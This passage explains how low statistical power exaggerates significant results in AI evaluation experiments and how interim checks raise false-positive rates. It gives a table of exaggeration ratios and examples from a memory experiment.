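An experiment with low power can produce a significant result only if the estimate is much larger than the likely true effect. In the two-task example, the standard error is 8.6 points, so a gap must reach about 17 points to be significant. If A's true lead were 5 points, only 9% of experiments would give a significant result. The significant gaps would average about 21 points, about four times the true lead, and 6% of them would favor B.

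The exaggeration depends only on the power:

| Power | Average significant estimate divided by the true difference |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 1.4 |
| 30% | 1.8 |
| 10% | 3.7 |

One result from the memory experiment may be an overestimate. On a second measure, whether the models responded alike to emotional content, full rewriting raised agreement by 0.050 on 86 notes (p = 0.010, not significant after correction for the six tests). The interval implies a standard error of about 0.019. If the true improvement were only 0.02, the experiment would have had a 19% chance of a significant result before correction, and the significant estimates would have averaged 0.047, close to the observed 0.050.

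Checking the results during an experiment creates a similar problem. Vadnere and Lonarkar checked their averages after 14, 19, 33, 43 and 108 notes. At several of the early checks, the effect of removing ambiguities on factual agreement looked the largest and most consistent, but it later shrank to 0.009. They continued to the planned end. A plan to stop at the first significant result would have made a false positive more likely. With five equally spaced checks at the 5% level, the overall false-positive rate is 14%.

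An evaluator who gets a surprising result from a small experiment can repeat the comparison with enough new runs to detect the smallest difference that matters. The estimate from the new runs alone does not have this upward bias if the evaluator reports it whether or not it is significant.
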